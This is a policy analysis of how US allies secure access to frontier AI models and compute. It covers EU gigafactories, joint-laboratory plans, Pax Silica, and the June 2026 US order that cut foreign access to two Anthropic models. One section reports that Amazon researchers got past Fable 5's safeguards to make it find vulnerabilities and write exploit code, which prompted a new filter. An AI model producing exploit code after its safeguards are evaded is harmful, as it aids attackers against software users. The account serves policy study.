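Leicht's threat is therefore most credible against a developer that rations its service for commercial reasons, since losing a working site to save some capacity makes no sense. The threat is much weaker against an American order, because the developer would rather lose one site abroad than face prosecution at home. Any single country is also far from reaching the 10% figure. Narvik's 100,000 planned chips would be 1% to 2% of the world total in Stanford HAI's 2026 report, and that total is growing quickly. Europe as a whole has roughly 5%.

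### The compute coalition

In a Carnegie paper published on 8 June 2026, Phillips-Robins, Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil propose that democracies build AI infrastructure together under American leadership. The paper appeared in the same month as the US order against foreign users of Anthropic's models. The proposed "compute coalition" would be a loose network without a formal organisation. Members would approve one another's investments faster and work together on minerals, safety research and rules for testing. They could also negotiate a successor to the Diffusion Framework that favoured members in American chip exports.

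The case rests on a financial model of a 100 MW data centre in ten countries, in which time to power is the most important variable. A major project takes about 22 months to go from approval to running chips in the Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The Emirati figure excludes the effects of the war with Iran. The paper therefore advises governments to offer speed instead of subsidies, and to ask for something in return. If a government could bring a project forward by a year, that would be worth about $550 million to the company. By the model's revenue figures, the government could ask for 10 MW of free computing for a little over two years in exchange and leave the company no worse off.

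The model is a rough guide because it assumes that data centres earn the same revenue in every country, even though a 5% rise in revenue adds more value than the Emirates' whole advantage over the United States. Microsoft's reported exit from Loughton over the grid connection fits the model well. OpenAI's complaint about British energy costs can be reconciled with it, because British industry pays several times the American price for electricity, and the model's figures imply that tripling the American price would cost more than a year's delay would.

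Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy acknowledge that hosting alone does not give a country control of the models, but their proposal for a coalition includes no guarantee of access. This is a serious gap for allies, because the coalition would depend on the US government, which is the one most able to cut them off. An agreement could fill the gap by requiring members to notify one another before restricting an existing service. Washington would have some reason to accept, since power shortages and local opposition make it harder to build all its data centres at home.

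### Conditions on investment approval in Australia

In 2026, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute proposed a more direct trade. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had given a speech saying he wanted frontier developers to invest in Australia and announcing a national framework for large data centres. Wroe's response in Open Forum, *In search of sovereign AI capability*, suggests that Australia's Foreign Investment Review Board demand "reasonable Australian access" to any model that a company trains in the country. The board could also require the company to reserve computing power for Australian research, training and inference. Wroe compares this to Pine Gap, the joint intelligence base in central Australia, where the country provides the location and receives a share of the intelligence that American technology collects.

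These conditions would be stronger than a memorandum. Australian law lets the government attach binding conditions to a foreign investment, seek penalties if the investor breaks them and in some cases order the investor to sell. The government would also set the conditions before construction, so it would not have to rely on the obsolescing bargain later.

The clause on reserved computing power is the sounder of the two, because inspectors can count machines. "Reasonable access" would need a definition, such as the same models at the same time and price as American customers. A company can also copy the weights to the United States as soon as it finishes training, leaving Australia little to withhold except the next training run. Australia could require a copy to stay in the country, but the US government might forbid that by reviving its repealed export control on weights.

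Developers can also build data centres elsewhere. Wroe names Canada, Japan and Norway as Australia's competitors, and says laboratories are already planning their computing capacity for 2027 and 2028. Developers object to Australia's copyright law, which makes training there legally risky. If Australia alone demanded access, it could lose the investment to a less demanding host. Several hosts could prevent this by agreeing on the same conditions.

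### Moving a laboratory abroad

In early 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, which would bar defence contractors from doing business with it. Some Europeans suggested inviting Anthropic to move to Europe. If the move were possible, it would protect European access from an American order more completely than any contract.

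Leicht argued in March 2026 against Anthropic moving to Europe. Anthropic was due to get about a million of Amazon's AI chips through a single American project, while the EU's entire public supercomputing network had about 57,000 AI chips. A move would also have delayed Anthropic's stock market listing and given OpenAI the chance to list first. Anthropic could not have counted on using its American data centres from abroad, because Washington could have restricted a foreign company's access to them. He thought even a public invitation would do harm, since Anthropic would have to reject it loudly to avoid further retaliation.

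He proposes that allies attract a sizeable minority of American developers' computing power and business instead. Governments could offer long contracts for public services and defence, and investment from pension and sovereign wealth funds. They would need copyright rules at least as permissive as America's, so that developers could train models in their countries as well as run them. Canada and a broad group of European countries could start. They would have to share the tax revenue and the costs, because one country would get the data centre while others helped to pay for it.

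The plan would give hosts more to bargain with, but Leicht would let the US government limit what technology moves abroad, because he expects Washington to retaliate if it sees the project as an attempt to take its AI companies. The US would probably restrict the newest weights and the largest training runs, which the allies would most need if they lost access.

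## Shared compute and plans for a joint laboratory, 2024 to spring 2026

Governments that want computing power under their own control can buy it together. European states have shared supercomputers since 2018, and the EU is now seeking bids for much larger AI data centres. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have also proposed a joint laboratory that would train its own frontier model.

### EuroHPC and the AI Factories

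The EU shares its supercomputers through EuroHPC, a public body in Luxembourg. According to *Info session AI Gigafactories* (EuroHPC JU, 2026), EuroHPC's board consists of the European Commission, 38 participating states and three private members. EU programmes supply about €4.1 billion, and national governments match the EU's contributions.

EuroHPC counts twelve supercomputers, though one of them, Alice Recoque in France, will not arrive until 2027. The strongest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) places JUPITER among the world's ten most powerful systems. That ranking is a poor guide to AI computing capacity because most AI companies do not enter their machines.

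EuroHPC has set up 19 AI Factories around these computers, in 16 countries, at a cost of €2.6 billion, or about €140 million each. The factories give start-ups and smaller companies free support, and researchers, companies and public bodies can apply for computing time, but the factories do not produce models of their own.

### The planned gigafactories

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a larger kind of site, the AI gigafactory, in February 2025. In July 2026, EuroHPC opened bidding for up to seven gigafactories, four medium and three large. A medium site must start with the equivalent of at least 25,000 H100 chips and grow to 75,000. A large one must start with 40,000 and grow to 100,000.

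The EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion of the €30 billion headline investment, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). That €1 billion pays for the first phase, with €100 million for each medium site and €200 million for each large one. Another €4 billion depends on the next long-term EU budget, which member states have yet to agree on. National governments must at least match the EU's money, and private investors would supply more than €20 billion.

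Governments promise to buy computing time once a site is running, rather than pay for its construction. This gives investors a guaranteed customer. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU's purchases cannot exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment. The operators must find other customers for the rest. These may include American cloud companies, whose services on the site "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". Open Future sees a contradiction, since the EU wants the gigafactories to reduce its dependence on those companies.

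The sites are open to public and private users in EuroHPC's participating states and in other countries the EU considers like-minded, including members of Pax Silica. Users from high-risk countries need EuroHPC's approval. The rules also require infrastructure that is immune from foreign legal interference. A site that runs on Nvidia chips cannot fully meet that requirement, because American export law still governs the chips' resale and repair. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm on access to hardware, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. But those companies cannot promise that the US government will let them deliver the hardware.

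Bids for the large sites were due on 3 December 2026. Agence Europe lists Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain as the countries backing them. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for medium sites to February 2027. In November, a consortium including Nokia and Nscale announced a Nordic-Baltic bid (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026). EuroHPC JU expects operators to start within 18 months of selection (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026), so the first sites would open in about mid-2028.

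### How far the machines would go

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* records that in March 2025 Colossus, a data centre in Memphis belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 AI chips, which had cost about $7 billion. A large gigafactory, once finished, could therefore have half the computing power that this one American site had in March 2025, three years before the first gigafactory is due to open.

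Chip counts alone do not show whether the European machines could train a strong model, but a rough estimate of training time helps. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision commonly used in training, and a well-run training job achieves perhaps 40% of that. Dividing 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in the Diffusion Framework, by the combined speed of a machine's chips at that rate gives the time a training run would take.

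| Machines | H100 equivalents | Days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | About 24,000 | 120 | Running |
| One large gigafactory, first phase | 40,000 | 72 | Expected in 2028 |
| One large gigafactory, complete | 100,000 | 29 | Depends on the next EU budget |
| Colossus in March 2025 | About 200,000 | 14 | Running |
| All seven gigafactories, complete | 600,000 | 5, if they could work as one | Depends on the next EU budget |

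JUPITER alone could thus pass the threshold in about four months if it ran nothing else. Europe has enough computing power for a single large training run, but a frontier laboratory also needs it for hundreds of experiments and failed attempts, and for serving the finished model to users.

A joint laboratory could not count on having whole gigafactories to itself either. If governments paid for 34% of the computing equipment and received the same share of machine time, seven finished sites would give them the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s. That is about as much computing power as Colossus had in early 2025, but it would be spread across at least seven countries. The total could be higher, because this estimate assumes sites of the minimum size and bidders can score extra points by offering more chips.

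### CERN for AI

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argued that Europe needed a new institution instead of a bigger version of the AI Factories. Its January 2025 plan, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), estimates that the proposed laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years. The laboratory would have about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips on at most five campuses. It would study how to make general-purpose AI reliable, then scale up the most promising methods.

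The budget is plausible for that much hardware. Each GB200 contains two B200 AI chips, so the order amounts to 400,000 B200s, or about 900,000 H100 equivalents. HSBC analysts estimated in 2024 that a rack of 36 superchips would cost around $3 million. At that price, the laboratory's racks would cost nearly $17 billion, about half its budget, leaving the rest for buildings, power and staff.

The schedule is harder to believe. If those chips used as much power per chip as Nscale planned for Loughton, they would need about 870 megawatts, nearly four times the capacity of the first stage of the Narvik site. In the Carnegie model, a major project takes almost three years in Britain and longer in Germany. The first three years might therefore pass before the main campuses opened, and by then the laboratory would want newer chips.

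Petropoulos and colleagues favour a joint undertaking as the legal form, a body the EU can set up for research programmes under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. EU governments can create one by qualified majority, without a new treaty that every national parliament would have to ratify. The first members would be EU and other European Economic Area states, and trusted research partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join later in lower tiers, with less access to sensitive technology.

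The member states would keep ultimate control through a board of representatives, with advice from two independent expert boards. Programme directors would have wide freedom to choose projects, an arrangement copied from ARPA, the American defence research agency. Some directors would fund universities and companies, while in-house teams would do the work that needed tighter security.

The plan depends on American chips at every stage. It appeared about two weeks after the Diffusion Framework, whose control on model weights would have applied to the laboratory.

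### The Oxford-led blueprint

In a November 2025 memo, Abecassis and colleagues consider democracies well beyond Europe. They use the term "bridge powers" for countries that have real strengths in AI but cannot each sustain a frontier laboratory. A partnership would let these countries share the fixed cost of training, so they would not have to choose between dependency and weakness. Abecassis and colleagues argue that existing and planned machines would probably be enough to produce frontier models within a few years, though members would have to invest much more to keep up.

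That forecast relied on a timetable that has slipped. Under the memo's timetable, Alice Recoque would arrive in 2026 and five gigafactories would follow by 2027, each with more than 100,000 chips, for a total of more than 500,000. The current rules guarantee the equivalent of only 220,000 H100s across all seven sites in their first phase, in about 2028. Several countries outside the EU could add machines, but by the memo's own count, the G7 had few known clusters outside the United States.

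Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the most expensive training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. The projections extend past growth, with training costs multiplying by 2.4 each year and cluster costs by 1.9. The memo includes Epoch AI's warning that the methods behind such figures are unreliable. If the projections are right, the €30 billion planned for gigafactories would buy more than one leading cluster in 2028, but the EU intends to spread the money over seven sites.

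The evidence that a joint laboratory could attract top talent is weaker than it sounds. The memo finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers either work outside the United States and China or originally came from elsewhere, and suggests that a joint laboratory could "call home" many of them. The count comes from Google Scholar profiles that list machine learning as a field. A French researcher who has spent fifteen years in California counts the same as one who works in Paris, and the total includes people from countries that would not be members. Citation counts also mostly favor older papers, while a laboratory needs engineers who can run today's largest training jobs, many of whom publish little. The figure shows that people born in the United States and China do not dominate the top of the field, but it does not measure how many researchers would move.

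The partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than it has members. Countries could contribute money, machines, data or staff and receive licences to the models in return. Governments would oversee appointed managers, who could make daily decisions without waiting for consensus. Abecassis and colleagues let the founders choose the legal form and decide whether to publish the models. They concede in their notes that the plan relies on continued access to chips, most of which American companies sell.

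### Airbus for AI

In *Airbus for AI*, Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) are sceptical of research consortia. They argue that bodies modelled on CERN have the wrong incentives for making a product and too little access to capital. More compute would not solve the problem of low adoption. National laboratories have trained models on some of the world's best supercomputers, but hardly anyone uses those models. Even Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the market in France, its home country, in 2025.

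Their August 2025 brief proposes a Public AI Company that would combine existing efforts. Each country would nominate a company or public laboratory, such as Mistral, Cohere or Japan's RIKEN. These members would share computing power, jointly carry out the expensive general stage of training and sell access through one API. Each member would then adapt the model to local languages and run it in its own data centres, much as national airlines fly aircraft from a common manufacturer.

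Tan and colleagues think the company could build its first product with ten people in three months, using 100,000 hours of chip time at a cost of about $150,000. That equals about 46 chips running continuously over that period, which is enough to build a service around existing open models but less than a five-hundredth of the computing needed for a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation run. The brief says that a $2 billion frontier model should not be the first product. A prototype on public machines also needs no new American chips. However, the brief gives no total budget for reaching the frontier, which would be the largest cost.

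*Public AI is the new multilateralism*, by Taylor and Tan, describes a group of laboratories and cloud providers that already pool machines in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia to serve Apertus, an open Swiss language model. Sharing inference is far easier than sharing a training run, since each machine can answer requests on its own. One of the providers is Amazon, so even this small network relies partly on an American company.

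### An American-led partnership

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, would include the United States. His paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2025), dated September 2024, proposes an international agency to check whether countries regulate frontier AI properly. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would export large numbers of advanced chips only to countries that passed. Access to chips would reward states that regulate, as access to nuclear materials rewards states that accept inspections.

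The United States, its allies and leading companies could then train frontier models together. They would promise to buy the next generation of chips in advance, build a pilot cluster and expand it if the pilot succeeded. Members could use the model through an API, or licensed organisations in each country could run copies of the weights under close monitoring. Belfield considers the F-35 fighter programme the closest precedent. The US government would make the main decisions and consult its allies, who could withdraw but would probably have no vote. The clusters would be in the United States, under American security.

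Belfield estimates that a frontier training run could use 2×10<sup>29</sup> operations by 2030, which would require tens of millions of H100 equivalents, 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. The number of chips is about right, since thirty million H100s would finish the run in a little over six months. But an H100 with its share of a server draws about 1.3 kilowatts, so thirty million would need nearly 40 gigawatts. The power estimate is right only if chips in 2030 do about eight times as much work per watt as an H100. Belfield acknowledges that the case for a joint project would be much weaker if scaling stopped producing gains or if better algorithms reduced the need for compute.

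Belfield compares the partnership with private and purely national projects on seven qualities. He judges it first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. The Secure Chips Agreement might eventually require chips that stop working unless an outside party keeps renewing their permission. Belfield wants this to deter smuggling, but it would also concern an ally worried about losing access. Chips already delivered keep running today, and the requirement would remove that protection, one of the few an importer has.

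He expects allies to bargain for a proper role by threatening to build without the United States, combining Dutch and East Asian chipmaking with British and Canadian talent. But he doubts the threat is credible, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American protection against China.

| Plan | Legal form | Money | Compute | What it needs from Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petropoulos and colleagues | EU joint undertaking | €30–35 billion over three years | About 900,000 H100 equivalents | Continued chip exports |
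| Abecassis and colleagues | Left to the founders | Tens of billions of dollars for infrastructure | Pooled public machines and gigafactories | Continued chip exports |
| Tan and colleagues | Public-private company | $150,000 for a prototype; no total | Existing public machines at first | Little at first, chip exports later |
| Belfield | Public-private partnership under US leadership | Hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 | Tens of millions of H100 equivalents by 2030 | Money, sites, security and leadership |

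### Objections and the planners' answers

Critics of joint laboratories often expect them to be too slow. All four plans try to let managers act quickly, whether through programme directors, appointed leaders or, in Tan and colleagues' plan, a start with four laboratories instead of twenty. EuroHPC offers a test because it is itself a joint undertaking under Article 187. Almost a year passed between the announcement of the gigafactories and the regulation that allowed them, and another six months before the call for bids. EuroHPC then extended the deadline for medium sites so that member states could finish their budget procedures. Most of this delay came from legislation and national budgets, which a laboratory director cannot speed up.

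Governments also like to spend money at home. The gigafactory rules tie each country's contribution to a site on its own territory, which helps explain why the EU plans seven sites rather than two. To resist this, the Centre for Future Generations limits the number of campuses in its plan, and Tan and colleagues reject permanent national quotas. A training run can be split between distant sites, but in an experiment Belfield cites, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train that way. Methods have improved since, and in 2024 the American company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters across three continents. That model was tiny by frontier standards, so relying on distributed training would be a considerable risk for a laboratory that needed to catch up.

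Frontier AI will keep advancing while the members build. The blueprint projects that a cluster matching the leader in 2025 would have cost about a seventh as much as the leading cluster in 2028. Abecassis and colleagues answer that the partnership should pursue better algorithms instead of matching American spending, and point to DeepSeek, the Chinese company that got close to the frontier on a small budget. They add that even a partial success would leave members with trained staff, data and infrastructure. The second argument is stronger, because richer competitors can copy a good algorithm and run it on more chips. Being some months behind could be acceptable to a country that needs a fallback model, but not to one that joined to match the best American systems in cyber defence.

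The choice between secrecy and openness is the hardest to settle, because the plans rely on both. Abecassis and colleagues hope to attract researchers with transparency and democratic control, yet note that leading laboratories depend on trade secrets. Petropoulos and colleagues would keep the sensitive work in-house and share the rest. Belfield says protection against foreign intelligence services would include intrusive vetting, travel restrictions, cramped windowless rooms and perhaps citizenship requirements. He expects such rules to slow research and drive staff away. They would be especially difficult for a laboratory that recruits from a dozen countries, since each government would have to trust the others' vetting. Publishing a model's weights would remove much of the need for secrecy, but would also give them to rivals.

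## How allies lost and regained access to two Claude models, April to July 2026

On 12 June 2026, before any of the proposed joint laboratories existed, the US government barred foreigners from using two new Anthropic models. This was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The government lifted the ban after 18 days, though some allied organisations waited much longer for access to one of the models.

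### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not put it on general sale because it was so good at breaking into software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Attackers could use the same skill, and no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to stop them. Anthropic therefore offered the model only to chosen defenders, through a programme also called Project Glasswing. The eleven partners it named at the launch were all American, among them Amazon, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations joined them. Partners used the model through an API and did not get its weights.

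Allied governments wanted the model for their own cyber defenders. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, was among the first outside the United States to examine it. The EU had to lobby for access. Anthropic offered it to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

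On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), did not name them. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* cites a Financial Times list that included Australia, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, as well as NATO and ENISA. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could start, and some probably had not done so when the ban came on 12 June.

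### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked dangerous requests about hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few Glasswing partners. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report, and officials contacted Anthropic on Friday 12 June. A source familiar with the company said it had 90 minutes to withdraw the model, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's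 chief executive, argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow.

At 5:21 that afternoon, Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. He ordered the company not to give either model to any foreign national without a licence. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect at once, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers that evening.

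Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that he had given no details of the danger. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and found that all could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the New York Times also reported that some of the officials involved came to regard the document that had prompted the alarm as misleading.

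### Why everyone lost access

Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough to comply, because the order also covered foreign citizens in the United States, such as a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Boston. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, and a payment card shows which bank issued it, but neither shows citizenship.

Business customers make nationality harder to verify. A bank's software may send thousands of requests through one account on behalf of employees whom Anthropic never sees. Greenberg Traurig warns that a ban based on nationality can reach internal tools and automated agents as well as people who log in directly. Anthropic would have needed identity documents from individuals and declarations from companies, which it could not collect in one evening. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the general shutdown to the company having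 "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

### The legal instrument

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. It can issue them quickly because they can skip the interagency review, by other departments, that licence applications go through. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that this letter had not gone through interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026).

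Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second ground concerns goods that might reach military intelligence services in listed countries, such as China and Russia, so it is hard to see how it justifies a ban on Canadians and Britons.

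The government also had to treat using a model as an export, although users never see its weights or code. That went against the bureau's opinions on remote access, which had let Chinese companies rent chips abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that under a 2016 rule, having potential access to a technology does not count as receiving it.

The government could reply that access gradually gives the technology away, because a rival can train its own model on a huge number of Fable's answers. The Harvard essay responds that engineers could already partly reconstruct a program's source code from the finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

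On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had skipped a legally required consultation. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Doubts about the order's legal basis did little to help the allies, because Anthropic obeyed within hours, before any court would have ruled.

### How access returned

The European Commission responded that export controls should not discriminate against partners. Henna Virkkunen, its digital chief, said Europe was not a security risk, as she had when objecting to the Diffusion Framework. The Commission also took its case to the White House, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Prime Minister Keir Starmer's office lobbied for a British exemption. An unnamed source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance"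 of special treatment, and officials indicated that any relaxation was more likely to apply worldwide, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

Meanwhile, Anthropic's engineers met American officials almost every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company, and Amodei met President Trump at the G7 summit in France.

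In a second letter on 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of organisations and their foreign employees, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the approved group as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic and the government were still discussing when Glasswing partners abroad could get Mythos 5.

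In return, Anthropic added a filter that blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon found. The filter also rejects harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so users abroad got back a slightly less convenient product. Anthropic promised the US government, but not allied governments, staff and computing power for testing, earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and quick warnings about serious bypasses.

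### The request to OpenAI

The US government was also concerned about OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, and two White House offices asked the company to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

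OpenAI complied on 26 June without an export order. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company argued that such a process should not become permanent because it kept the best tools from defenders and "global partners who need them". OpenAI opened the preview worldwide on 7 July and released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the first partners got it.

A White House official denied that the government had cleared the release, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "No such permission is required or granted." The official cited Trump's executive order of 2 June, which makes testing before release voluntary. But Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

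| Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | General release | Selected Glasswing partners | Unreleased |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers | Unreleased |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations | Small group known to the US government |
| 1–8 July | General release | Approved US organisations | Preview, open worldwide from 7 July |
| From 9 July | General release | Gradual extension abroad; ENISA was testing it by September | General release |

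### What allied users lost

Most users lost little, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, too short a time for many companies to have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. The most likely exceptions were companies whose software switched automatically to the newest model. Greenberg Traurig advised them to find every connection set up this way and redirect it. Customers in the United States faced this work as much as those abroad.

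Cyber defenders had more to lose. Axios wrote that the shutdown had "stunted" allies' cyber capabilities but gave no figures, and nobody appears to have published a count of services interrupted or vulnerabilities missed. Some early partners, however, could still use the older Mythos Preview, which Lutnick's letter did not name. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* identifies two of them, Cisco and Dragos, both American. It was unclear how Anthropic decided who kept the preview.

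ENISA's case is the best documented. It had been invited to use Mythos 5 but did not yet have access when it lost the invitation, although some reports list it among the organisations that the order cut off. It was testing the model by September, more than three months after the original offer. The order caused only part of the delay, because ENISA and Anthropic also spent months negotiating what ENISA could do with the model. By September Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive. Britain's AI Security Institute did not get Mythos 5.1 to test either, although the US controls had ended in June.

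### A passing failure or lasting control

Before June, an ally could still doubt that the US government would cut off access to a commercial AI model, or that it could do so quickly. In June, the government did so with one letter, within a few hours. Britain had no say in the decision, even though it had tested Fable 5's safeguards, and there are no reports that the US government warned its allies beforehand.

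Several French politicians went further and called the order a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, disputes this in *The Anthropic episode*. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, Americans included. No American law clearly allows the government to recall an AI model, so they turned to export controls, which regulate only what foreigners receive. On his account, the order referred to foreign nationals because export controls were the legal tool available.

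Christakis argues persuasively that the order was not meant to coerce Europe. In the main accounts, Washington demanded concessions from Anthropic and none from its allies. Fortune (2026) suggests that the order may have had more to do with the government's feud with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That would be a bad reason for the order, but it would not be aimed at Europe. Christakis also argues that Americans suffered equally, but this was true only for the first two weeks. From 26 June, approved American organisations had access to Mythos 5 while their allied counterparts did not.

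The argument that the loss of access was a temporary failure rests on how badly the US government handled the dispute. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes American policy as volatile, and Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that personality clashes and poor communication made the dispute worse. If the government had had a settled procedure, it might have had Anthropic fix the filter while the model stayed online.

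Others expected more cut-offs. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) describes the order as a step towards making them normal. The request to OpenAI is better evidence for this view than the order. Officials influenced who got OpenAI's model first even though the company had cooperated with the government from the start and they were not responding to a known bypass of its safeguards. They were also preparing a formal process for assessing later models. Since new models keep getting better at hacking, the government will have the same reason to intervene again.

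Abrupt bans on models already in use may therefore be rare, while short delays before release may become routine. Key (2026) warns in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that frequent blocks would leave British companies that build on American models behind their American rivals. Americans also lost access in June, which gave the US government a reason to end the ban quickly. If developers start verifying their customers' nationality, a future order could cut off only the allies, and few American customers would have reason to complain.

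## Access through alliances and approved lists, December 2025 to December 2026

Australia, Britain, Japan and South Korea lost access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. Six months earlier, they had helped the United States found Pax Silica, a group for securing the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and chips to data centres. Its members have promised to try to share AI technology with trusted partners, but access to the newest models has depended more on Washington's lists of approved users than on membership.

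### The founding declaration

The United States, Israel, Singapore and the four allies signed the founding text on 12 December 2025, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which have money and energy to offer, joined next.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is a short statement of intent with no deadlines, budget or procedure for settling disputes. The signatories want to reduce excessive dependencies, act against dumping, and cooperate in enforcing their controls on sensitive technology. They also encourage joint work on many technologies, including "frontier foundation models".

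In the only sentence on access, the signatories "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. That presumably includes models, but the signatories did not define a trusted partner or state that signing makes a country one. Because they promised only to try, an ally could hardly accuse Washington of breaking its commitment if it withheld a model. Washington could also cite the passage on protecting sensitive technology to justify withholding it.

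In March 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the access clause as a reversal of the Diffusion Framework and said it had no licensing requirement "yet". Three months later, members of Pax Silica got no exemption from the ban on Anthropic's models.

### The European signatures

Ten more countries joined Pax Silica in late June, while the ban was still in force, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The Dutch trade minister signed on 23 June, and the European Commission signed for the EU two days later. The Commission's notice, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), cites secure chip supplies and new business for European companies but does not mention access to models. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), by the Washington think tank ITIF, reports 25 signatories by August, though other counts give 24.

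The Dutch had bargaining power because ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the government signed the declaration while lobbying against a US bill that would let Washington block some of ASML's sales to China. According to a Dutch opinion piece, *Nederland slaapwandelt de Amerikaanse AI-hegemonie in* (de Leeuw and Rezvani), Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, openly valued the port of Rotterdam and the Dutch supply chain for these machines. The declaration gave the Dutch neither a concession on the bill nor a firm promise of access to models in return.

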